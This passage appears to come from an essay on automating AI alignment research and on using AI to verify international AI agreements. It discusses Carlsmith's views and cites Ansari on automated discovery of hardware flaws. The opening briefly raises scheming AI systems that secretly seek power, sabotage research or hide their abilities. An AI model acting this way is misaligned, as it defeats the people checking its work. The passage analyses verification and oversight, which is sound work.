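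A scheming system, one that secretly pursues power, could also sabotage its research or hide some of its abilities. Even honest systems might lack good examples to learn from, or their developers might not give them enough time and computing power. Carlsmith therefore still wants developers to slow down, but doubts that the world will manage a long pause and so puts great weight on automation.

If this route works, the most valuable human alignment research now may be on ways to check what automated researchers produce. A small amount of this work could make a very large amount of AI labour usable, so automation wouldn't reduce its value. In a hard world, the route fails however well people prepare.

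Some parts of verification should automate well. Attacking a security design gives a clear result, and Ansari cites a case in which automated tools rediscovered flaws in the protected areas of small processors that people had found only by hand. An AI system that can find such flaws could test a network tap against thousands of attacks before anyone installs it. It could also help a state find ways to cheat, so a state with better AI might have an advantage over the inspectors.

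Other parts would still take human time, because engineers have to install the equipment, each side has to take it apart, and officials have to agree on what counts as a violation. An American AI system's approval of a design gives a Chinese inspector no reason to trust it, and in a hard world the Americans shouldn't fully trust that approval either. AI could shorten the years of design work without speeding up most of these other steps, so a researcher who expects rapid automation has more reason to arrange joint tests and pilot installations than to write another design.
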